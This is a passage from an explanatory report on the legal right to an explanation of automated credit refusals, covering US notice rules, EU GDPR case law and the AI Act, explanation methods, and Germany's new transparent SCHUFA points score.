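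The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because circulars do not bind lenders and the duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation. Lenders may notice a change in enforcement, because the Bureau announced in the same notice that it would reduce its own enforcement to what statutes require. It also noted that states, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking agencies have their own powers.

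### What changed in April 2026

The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that harmed one group much more than others, unless the rule met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The Bureau now holds that ECOA does not allow claims based on this test. The other two changes narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programmes reserved for particular groups.

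None of this affects the duty to give reasons. Congress wrote that duty into the Act, so the Bureau could not have abolished it by amending a regulation.

But the reasons have become less useful for one of their original purposes. A notice might reveal that a lender counted an applicant's rental history against her. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. Under the amended regulation, however, a proxy is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, and a notice can hardly reveal that intention. Cooley notes that claims based on effects may still be possible under state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

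### Finding the source of a wrong entry

Anna's best protection comes from another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, PYMNTS notes, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of her file, and she can dispute anything in it. The company normally has 30 days to investigate. In the US, Anna could therefore learn from one letter that a collection entry counted against her and whom to ask about it. The lender doesn't have to reconsider her application if the entry is removed, so she may need to apply again.

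A refused applicant has weaker rights if the lender got the information from somewhere other than a reporting company. She then has to write to the lender to learn what kind of information it was.

In its mass withdrawal, the Bureau also withdrew two documents relevant to cases like Anna's. One was a 2021 opinion that reporting companies fail in their duty of accuracy if they match records to people by name alone, which is how a stranger's debt could end up on her file. The other was a circular on investigating disputes. The companies still have statutory duties to be accurate and to investigate, but people in Anna's position can no longer cite these documents as the Bureau's current reading of those duties.

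Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, required organisations that used AI in important decisions to give people the principal reasons for an unfavourable outcome, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect and returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, so the 2024 text may not reflect Colorado lenders' current duties to applicants.

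### What supervisors want to know

Bank supervisors look at models mainly because bad ones can cost banks money. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 definition said only "adverse consequences".

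Under the new guidance, good practice means documenting a model's design and assumptions, having independent experts challenge it, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it in use. A bank that can't easily assess a model's theory may instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The same principles apply to models bought from suppliers, even if the bank never sees the code or the training data.

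The agencies have made their model risk guidance fairly lenient. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. Supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for ignoring it, though they still can for unsafe practices or breaking the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and simple arithmetic, even though ECOA applies to refusals based on either. A formula as short as Anna's might therefore not count as a model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, scrapped its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

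*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking supervisor, explicitly covers AI models and takes effect in May 2027. It counts operational and reputational harm as model risk, as well as financial harm. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles have applied since May 2024 to banks approved to use their own models for calculating capital. When these banks judge how complex a model is, they may consider how interpretable and explainable it is, and whether its design or data could be biased. Both sets of rules concern what a bank understands about its models, and neither gives a refused customer a right to an explanation.

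### The comptroller's AI framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order.

The OCC's framework covers lending decisions and has six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. A bank may rate each use of AI by factors including how serious and reversible its decisions are, how much it affects customers, and how explainable it is. The OCC states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and acknowledges that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach. But almost everything in the framework describes what a bank "may" do. Newsroom America's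 *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations and that banks need not use it to assess themselves.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, its director of AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can claim its processes are credible. His colleague Phillip Basil criticised the OCC for leaving out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and for being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) also mentions an earlier report in which the group called for independent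 audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation whenever a lender uses AI in an adverse credit decision.

The criticism is partly right. The OCC mentions explainability, but the framework gives examiners no test of whether the reasons in a notice match the model. Basil also has a point about consistency, since banks don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet setting one is listed among the things a board may do. The guaranteed explanation is less new, because ECOA already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Audits would add more than that guarantee if the auditors checked the reasons as well as the predictions.

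### Why a sound model can leave a refusal unexplained

Under the April guidance, a model is more important if it affects a larger portfolio, and it performs well if its predictions match outcomes across many loans. These measures would not reveal one false entry in Anna's file.

Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals mistaken approvals much better than mistaken refusals. The bank learns whether the people it approved repaid, but it can only estimate whether the people it refused would have, for example from their records with other lenders.

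The software that selects and words the reasons in Anna's notice is separate from the model. The bank's experts may understand the model well, and the bank could validate it thoroughly, without ever testing that software.

### Evidence on results

In 2022, researchers from Stanford and FinRegLab tested seven companies' explanation tools on lending models. Some tools reliably identified features that drove the models' predictions, but no tool did best on every test. This suggests that lenders can accurately explain complex models' decisions if they choose and check their tools carefully.

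Some lenders had not checked the methods they used to pick reasons for adverse action notices. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had directed lenders to test and validate those methods. Such findings may become rarer. Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026), in *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month*, cite a news report that the Bureau expected to conduct fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, all virtual. From 2020 to 2024, it averaged over 600 "supervisory events" a year. The two categories may not match exactly, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

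States have pursued some cases. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's automated lending models had discriminatory effects and that its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement doesn't establish how many notices were wrong, or whether any applicant lost a chance to correct her file because of them.

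Public data can't settle that question either. Most US mortgage lenders must report their reasons for refusals to the government, so anyone can count how often lenders cite credit history or debt. But if a lender's software picks the wrong reason, the lender will report that reason to the government as well.

The evidence that disputes can correct credit files is better. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, 21% got a reporting company to change something after they disputed it, 13% had their credit score change as a result, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. In a 2015 follow-up with people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, about 70% still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong.

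These people had not recently been refused a loan, and someone guided them through their whole reports. A refused applicant gets a letter with up to four reasons and must decide on her own whether to request the file. The Commission's figures show what she might achieve by requesting it, but not how many people request their files because of a notice, or how many of those who succeed eventually get the loan.

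## The right to an explanation in European law

American lenders must give or offer reasons to the applicants they refuse, whereas in the European Union a refused applicant generally has to ask for them. Most EU law on explaining automated decisions comes from data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. For almost seven years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles anyone to an explanation of a particular decision.

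### The dispute over the wording

Recital 71 of the GDPR says that a person should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision about her. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding. The binding text on automated decisions, Article 22, gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision, but it doesn't mention an explanation.

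Supporters of a right to explanation relied instead on Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for what an organisation must tell people unprompted, usually before it has decided anything. Sceptics concluded that the phrase must mean the same in all three places, so a general description of the system would be enough. Anna's lender could then have told her only that it considers income, unpaid debts and account age.

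Radtke's *Right to explanation* sets out the case against this reading. A request under Article 15 would be pointless if it produced only the general description that people should already have, and an organisation can be more specific once it has made the decision. Radtke adds that in a case about the recipients of personal data, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had already read Article 15 as requiring more specific information than Articles 13 and 14.

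### When a credit score is itself a decision

The CJEU first had to decide who owes the applicant an explanation, because many companies buy scores from a credit bureau. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase any she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

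Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The first condition, that there be a decision, was the difficult one. The Court held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, even though it could. The bank might have that duty but generally wouldn't have the information.

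Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The judgment therefore also means that a credit bureau whose scores count as decisions needs one of these exceptions.

The judgment's reach depends on how lenders use the score. It was less clear whether a score is a decision than whether the other conditions were met, and the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders' practice (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank that treats the score as one consideration among several may fall outside the ruling, and an applicant can't see how much weight the bank gave it. *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, extends the judgment to decisions based on AI.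 On that view, Anna's case would still fall under Article 22 if her lender had a reviewer who almost always followed the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The dispute about explanations reached the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already disclosed.

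Dun & Bradstreet lost in October 2019. The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that she couldn't work out from this answer how the company had arrived at her score.

That decision became final, but CK still had to get it enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for this, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more since losing. She took the city to court. The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least:

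- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value the company had assigned her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

For Anna, the last item would reveal that every income up to 30,000 euros counts the same.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

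In 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what an explanation must contain and whether the recipient must be able to verify it. It also asked what should happen if the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

### What the company has to explain

On 27 February 2025, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned from the provision's purpose that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

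The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if its model is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough in her case.

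The Court gave less help on how to verify an explanation. It said that the general right of access in Article 15 let CK check her personal data and also covered the credit profile the operator had received. Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. But the Court did not say that she must be able to test for herself whether an explanation matches the model. A false explanation would breach the company's duty, though the person who receives it may be unable to tell that it is false.

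### The procedure for trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country can't fix in advance the result of a balance that depends on the individual case. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal its secrets or other people's data, the procedure is now as follows:

1. The company gives the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court.
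2. The authority or court weighs the applicant's interest in seeing it against the interests of the company and any third parties.
3. It decides how much the applicant may see.

The balance may limit what she learns, but the result should not be a refusal to tell her anything.

This is better than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy. But a company that sends a vague letter without mentioning secrets may never have to hand anything over unless the applicant complains. CK complained and won, but more than five years later she was still trying to get her explanation.

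### Two answers to Anna

Suppose a program refused Anna without a human reviewer, and she asks the lender to explain. This answer would fail the Court's standard:

> We assess applications with a recognised statistical method that considers financial circumstances and payment history. Your result was below the required level. We cannot give further details because our scoring method is a trade secret.

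It doesn't tell her which of her data the lender used or how they led to the refusal, and it treats secrecy as a sufficient reason not to explain further. Sending her the formula with its letters I, D and L would be more honest but hardly easier to understand.

The following answer might pass:

> A computer program refused your loan application. It used three facts about you: your income is 30,000 euros or less, your bank account is more than three years old, and an outside register lists a debt-collection entry under your name. You scored 300 points and needed 480. Without the entry you would have scored 550, and with an income above 30,000 euros you would have scored 500. Either change alone would have been enough for us to approve the loan. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

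Anna would see at once that the entry is not hers. A letter that mentioned only the higher income would give her a true counterfactual but probably not a sufficient explanation, because she couldn't tell from it that the lender had used the entry.

Even the better letter leaves out why an old debt should count against a borrower. The judgment doesn't clearly require that reason, but the justification Górski argues for would include it.

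Anna also has a right to a copy of her personal data, whether or not the decision was automated, and a right to have errors in it corrected. In a case like hers, these older, less well-known rights may be more useful than the new right to an explanation.

### Three rights compared

Two other EU laws give people a right to an explanation. The new Consumer Credit Directive covers lending, and the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems in listed fields, including credit scoring, employment and education.

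| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk AI system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
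| Who must answer | The organisation responsible for the decision, including a credit bureau whose score is decisive | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
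| Applies from | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 December 2027 in practice |

The directive is the easiest for a borrower to use. If a loan officer considers Anna's score but makes the decision himself, the decision may no longer be solely automated, and Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. The directive would still apply, because her assessment involved automated processing. It also lets her give her view and ask the lender to review the decision. However, the details can differ between countries because a directive works through national laws.

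It may also reopen part of the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed. The lender has to explain the logic of the assessment but may not know that logic if it bought the score from a bureau. Presumably, either lenders will have to demand explanations from the bureaus, or applicants will have to ask the bureaus separately under the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment doesn't change Article 86 or its date, but it postpones the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Together, the provisions seem to leave Article 86 with nothing to apply to until then, though a court could read them differently.

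Many existing systems may remain exempt even after that date, because the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Lenders will need to consider whether retraining a credit model on new data would count as a significant change.

Article 86 also doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, because the directive covers it. Radtke thinks Article 86 adds little to the GDPR, except for explaining the AI system's role in the procedure, such as how several systems interacted. He sees no significant difference in scope between the two laws. That seems to overlook decisions in which a person takes a real part, since Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely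 automated. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had looked at an AI ranking may therefore gain more from Article 86 than a borrower.

### Matching methods to legal demands

None of these laws specifies which explanation method a company must use. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for these methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and company directors' duties. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. The methods' main weaknesses were in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. Correctness matters a great deal under the 2025 judgment because a company must explain what it "actually applied", so it can't safely rely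 on an approximation it hasn't checked.

Sovrano and colleagues tried to turn the AI Act into something engineers can use. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties Article 86 requires. An explanation must cover one decision after the fact, include the features that mattered and no others, stay stable when the data barely change, and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts as a partial requirement. The researchers rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and divided the ratings by 5. In simplified notation, the score for Article 86 is

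S = (F + R + B) / 3

F is faithfulness, the average of the ratings for including only features that mattered and for missing none. B is brevity. R is robustness, which gives manipulation half the weight of stability:

R = (stability + 0.5 · resistance to manipulation) / 1.5

Applied to the published ratings, the formula gives these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
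|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules built with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP would still come first, with 0.71, if its rather generous stability rating of 4 were lowered to 2. The rankings also held when the researchers varied the legal weights of the individual properties. The equal weighting of the three categories matters more. If brevity counted double, which would be defensible given the Court's emphasis on concise explanations, Anchors would overtake SHAP by 0.76 to 0.75.

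Sovrano and colleagues based the ratings on expert judgement, revising a first draft from ChatGPT, and they say that a high score does not prove compliance. The ratings also leave out how a company presents the results to people, a large omission for Article 86, which requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful". A bare list of SHAP values could score 0.80 and still leave Anna unsure what to do with −180. No method in the table can explain the system's role in the decision procedure, which Article 86 also requires, because that role depends on what the lender's staff do with the output.

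The Court suggested only one form of explanation, the counterfactual. Counterfactuals do poorly on robustness because DiCE, a tool that generates them, can return different ones each time it runs. The Court didn't say which counterfactual a company should choose when several are true.

### How much the 2025 judgment helps

Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, doubt that the Court's ruling helped consumers. Like Huang and Grote, they worry that a company can pick the counterfactuals that suit it, which outsiders without access to the model will find hard to detect. They also object to the Court's refusing access to the formula on the grounds that consumers wouldn't understand it. An expert working for consumers might understand it, and could audit the model or support a lawsuit.

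One proposal is for a neutral body, probably a public one, to examine the models and produce standardised explanations for anyone who asks. This would deal with the companies' conflict of interest, but it would be expensive, and the body would need to keep up with every change to every company's model.

The article *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. It acknowledges that explanations must now be understandable, but criticizes the Court for excluding in-depth technical information and introducing a burdensome balancing procedure.

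The judgment says that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't rule out showing one to an applicant, so the criticism of the Court's treatment of formulas goes slightly too far. Radtke reads the judgment as requiring courts to consider disclosing the algorithm, perhaps with restrictions, where someone needs it to assess the company's information. But few people will go to court over a phone contract, and an applicant may have to do so before an expert can look at the model.

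Langenbucher and Bauer also point out that CK faced two automated decisions, the score and the operator's refusal, which probably depended on a minimum score. The case covered only the score. Dun & Bradstreet could explain it fully, and CK still might not learn how much higher it needed to be.

Companies' lawyers read the judgment as a compromise. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, advises that companies can no longer simply invoke trade secrets but don't have to disclose the algorithm itself. It adds that the Court gave no further detail on how to describe the "procedure and principles". Three of the lawyers who wrote the post represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case, so they have reason to stress the limits of the duty to explain, but they describe the judgment accurately on these points.

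In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls on regulators to issue guidelines on Article 86 that would encourage companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. BEUC says a company that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give reasons for refusing one within a short deadline. It also wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as inadequate human oversight or biased data, and complain to the authorities.

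Unprompted explanations would help people who don't know they have a right to ask, and would bring European practice closer to the American notice. The last demand is harder to meet in a letter that must also be concise. In the British credit-card experiment, people given fuller explanations overlooked more of the model's faulty reasoning. Evidence about data quality or oversight would probably be more useful to a regulator than to Anna.

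### Requests, refusals and fines

Some regulators acted before the Court ruled. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined the bank Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros, citing Article 15(1)(h) among other provisions, according to Enforcement Tracker. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. When he asked why, it gave him only general information about its scoring procedure, according to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

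Hamburg's authority announced a similar fine of 492,000 euros in September 2025. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) says that a financial company's algorithms had rejected credit card applications from creditworthy people. Those who asked for an explanation received boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

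In both cases the applicants looked creditworthy, so they had good reason to question the refusals. Someone with a low income and an apparent unpaid debt might assume the refusal was correct. The fines punish the companies for poor explanations, but they don't establish that the refusals were wrong or that anyone later received a card.

The privacy group noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people for their data from CRIF, another credit bureau. It analysed over 40,000 records of queries about them and found that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores. According to noyb, people often didn't know that their data were being used for scoring, and the explanations of how it worked were often cursory or inadequate. The group campaigns against these practices, and the participants may not be typical, but the requests give some idea of how often scores are shared.

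A complaint that noyb supported led to the clearest application of the SCHUFA judgment so far. An Austrian energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later, using a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that no person had taken part in the decision. It accepted that the supplier needed automated screening to enter into contracts, but reprimanded the company for not telling customers enough about the screening. KSV1870's score was unlawful because the bureau had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. The authority banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about this customer, but not about others, for automated decisions unless the customer consents.

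## Germany's credit score that people can calculate themselves

Complex models make it hard to give the explanations that European law now requires. A company can avoid this by using an interpretable model, whose formula is itself the explanation. SCHUFA, the credit bureau in the 2023 judgment, did so on 17 March 2026 by introducing a score that people can calculate from a published table of points.

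### How developers build a points table

A points table gives a fixed number of points for each fact about a person and adds them up. A developer can derive one from past loans:

1. Collect past borrowers who are known to have repaid or defaulted, with the data the lender had when they applied.
2. Sort each feature into bands, such as bank accounts up to three years old and older ones.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates how much each band changes the odds of repayment when the other features stay the same.
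4. Convert these estimates into points and round them.
5. Choose a threshold.

The regression uses logarithms, which turn multiplying the odds into adding points. If b is the regression's weight for a band, then

points = k · b / ln 2

where k is the number of points the developer wants a doubling of the odds to be worth. Suppose Anna's lender set k at 50. Its formula gives 50 points for an old account, so b is 0.69 and an old account doubles the odds of repayment. A higher income gives 100 points to an applicant with no debt-collection entry, which means four times the odds.

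The lender's extra deduction for a low income combined with an entry wouldn't fit into an ordinary points table, where each feature adds or subtracts the same number of points for everyone. Leaving out the deduction would make the score easier to explain, but less accurate if people with both problems are an especially bad risk.

### The argument for interpretable models and what they cost

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), a well-known paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues for such models. She argues that an explanation produced after the fact can't always match the black-box model, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who receive it can't tell which.

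Rudin also denies that black boxes are usually more accurate when the data consist of well-defined features, as they do in lending. Given predictive multiplicity, there is a good chance that at least one of the most accurate models is simple enough to read. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal is for organisations to report how accurate their interpretable alternatives are.

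Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending using more than 130 pieces of information. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of files with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 11% of files with twelve. Anna's case shows that even one of three features can be wrong, but a short list is easier to check.

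Rudin's stricter proposal applies only where an interpretable model performs as well as a black box, so a lender has to compare their performance. In 2018, she and her colleagues entered a competition in which the American scoring company FICO asked for explanations of black-box credit models. They submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

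A more recent test found a larger gap. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid gets a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. A logistic regression achieved 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, so the neural network would put about six more of every 100 such pairs in the right order.

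The interpretable model wasn't fair either. Its disparate-impact ratio, which compares a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions with that of other applicants, was 0.67, where 1 means equal rates. The neural network did worse, at 0.58. But after correcting for bias, Alcarva obtained a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, so a complex model could beat the uncorrected simple one on both measures. These results come from one lender, and a points table with rounded weights might do better or worse than this regression. Still, they show that Rudin's condition of equal performance doesn't always hold in credit scoring.

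### The twelve criteria

SCHUFA has data on about 68 million people in Germany, nearly the whole adult population. Banks, phone companies, online shops and landlords use its scores. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, says the old scores used about 250 data attributes, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, says about 100 criteria. The larger figure may count all the criteria SCHUFA could choose from, since BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, refers to twelve out of 250 possible criteria.

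The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. People can see their data and score in a free online account, and SCHUFA updates the score every quarter.

Jonas, an invented 26-year-old, moved three months ago for a new job and opened a second current account. Two online shops checked his credit this year, several months apart. He has had his first bank account, which has an overdraft, for four years. He has never had a credit card or a loan, and his bank has verified his identity. The table shows the range for each criterion and his points:

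| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100: recently settled | 264: none | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0: three or more | 117: none | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0: four or more | 99: none or one | 71 |
| Age of current address | 0: up to seven months | 94: 20 years | 0 |
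| Age of oldest credit card | 0: under six months | 81: 15 years | 24 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0: under three months | 69: 20 years | 23 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0: three or more | 66: none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0: over six years | 61: no loan, or up to three years | 61 |
| Mortgage or similar property loan | 0: none | 55: has or guarantees one | 0 |
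| Identity check | 0: none reported | 38: reported | 38 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0: under one year | 36: over two years, or none | 36 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0: open or ended badly | 19: repaid | 9 |
| **Total** | **100** | **999** | **674** |

The figures for nine criteria come from SCHUFA's own descriptions. Those for newest credit line, new instalment loans and remaining term come from a table in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), which Jäger compiled from SCHUFA's website two days after the launch. Other accounts differ, and Huertas's list includes the person's age, which is not one of SCHUFA's criteria.

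According to Expatica, a guide for foreigners in Germany, scores of 776 or more count as outstanding, 709 to 775 as good, 642 to 708 as acceptable, and lower scores as sufficient. Jonas's score is therefore "acceptable". Without the second account, he would have 35 more points, just enough for "good". He can work this out himself, without relying on a company to choose a counterfactual for him.

He can also see exactly where he lost the 325 points between his score and the maximum of 999: 94 for his address, 57 for having no old credit card, 55 for having no mortgage, and so on. This calculation needs no sampling, and the order in which he considers the criteria doesn't affect the result. He would learn more by comparing himself with a typical customer, though, because few people score close to 999.

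One event can affect several criteria in the table, which makes some consequences easy to miss. Someone with no recent inquiries who gets a first credit card loses 35 points for the inquiry. According to SCHUFA, she also loses 24 points because having no card earns 24 and a new card earns none. After a year, the card earns 23 points, still less than having no card.

### What the table would do for Anna

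A company can report a debt to SCHUFA if, among other conditions, the customer hasn't disputed it, has received at least two written reminders and has been warned that it may be reported. These conditions wouldn't protect Anna, because the reminders would have gone to her namesake. If the debt were still unpaid, SCHUFA would calculate no score for her, regardless of her address and her old bank account, and would just tell companies that a payment default exists.

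If the namesake had paid the debt, Anna would have a score, but it would be 164 points too low at first. The gap would shrink to 129 points after a year and 112 after two, and SCHUFA deletes settled defaults after three years.

She could see from the published points how much the entry lowered her score, but she would discover the entry itself only by looking at her data in the free account. Jäger lists mistaken identity among the recurring errors and advises people to write to SCHUFA with evidence and demand deletion. The creditor has to correct some errors, such as a missing note that a debt has been paid.

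### Who moved up, who moved down and who uses the score

According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same class under the new system, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, most often from outstanding to good. If these percentages apply to everyone on file, more than five million people moved down.

The evidence on accuracy also comes from SCHUFA, which says that the score still predicts defaults well and that tests by its business customers confirmed this. Those customers lose money when a score is wrong, so they had a reason to test it properly. But they are not independent of SCHUFA, and Huertas reports no accuracy figure, such as an AUC, and no test by an outsider. He advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough for them or whether they need more data or their own models.

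SCHUFA said about 25% of the companies that had used its old industry scores were using the new score when it launched, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected this to rise to about 50% by the end of 2026, including 25 of the largest 100. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so the old scores for six industries can remain in use until the end of 2028.

People see the same score as a company only if that company has switched to the new score, although SCHUFA advertises that people and companies now see the same one. Jonas might see 674 in his account while his bank refuses him because of an old score that he can't calculate. Christine Steffen, a consumer adviser quoted by Jäger, criticised the transition because it remains unclear which score a company is using and how SCHUFA calculated it.

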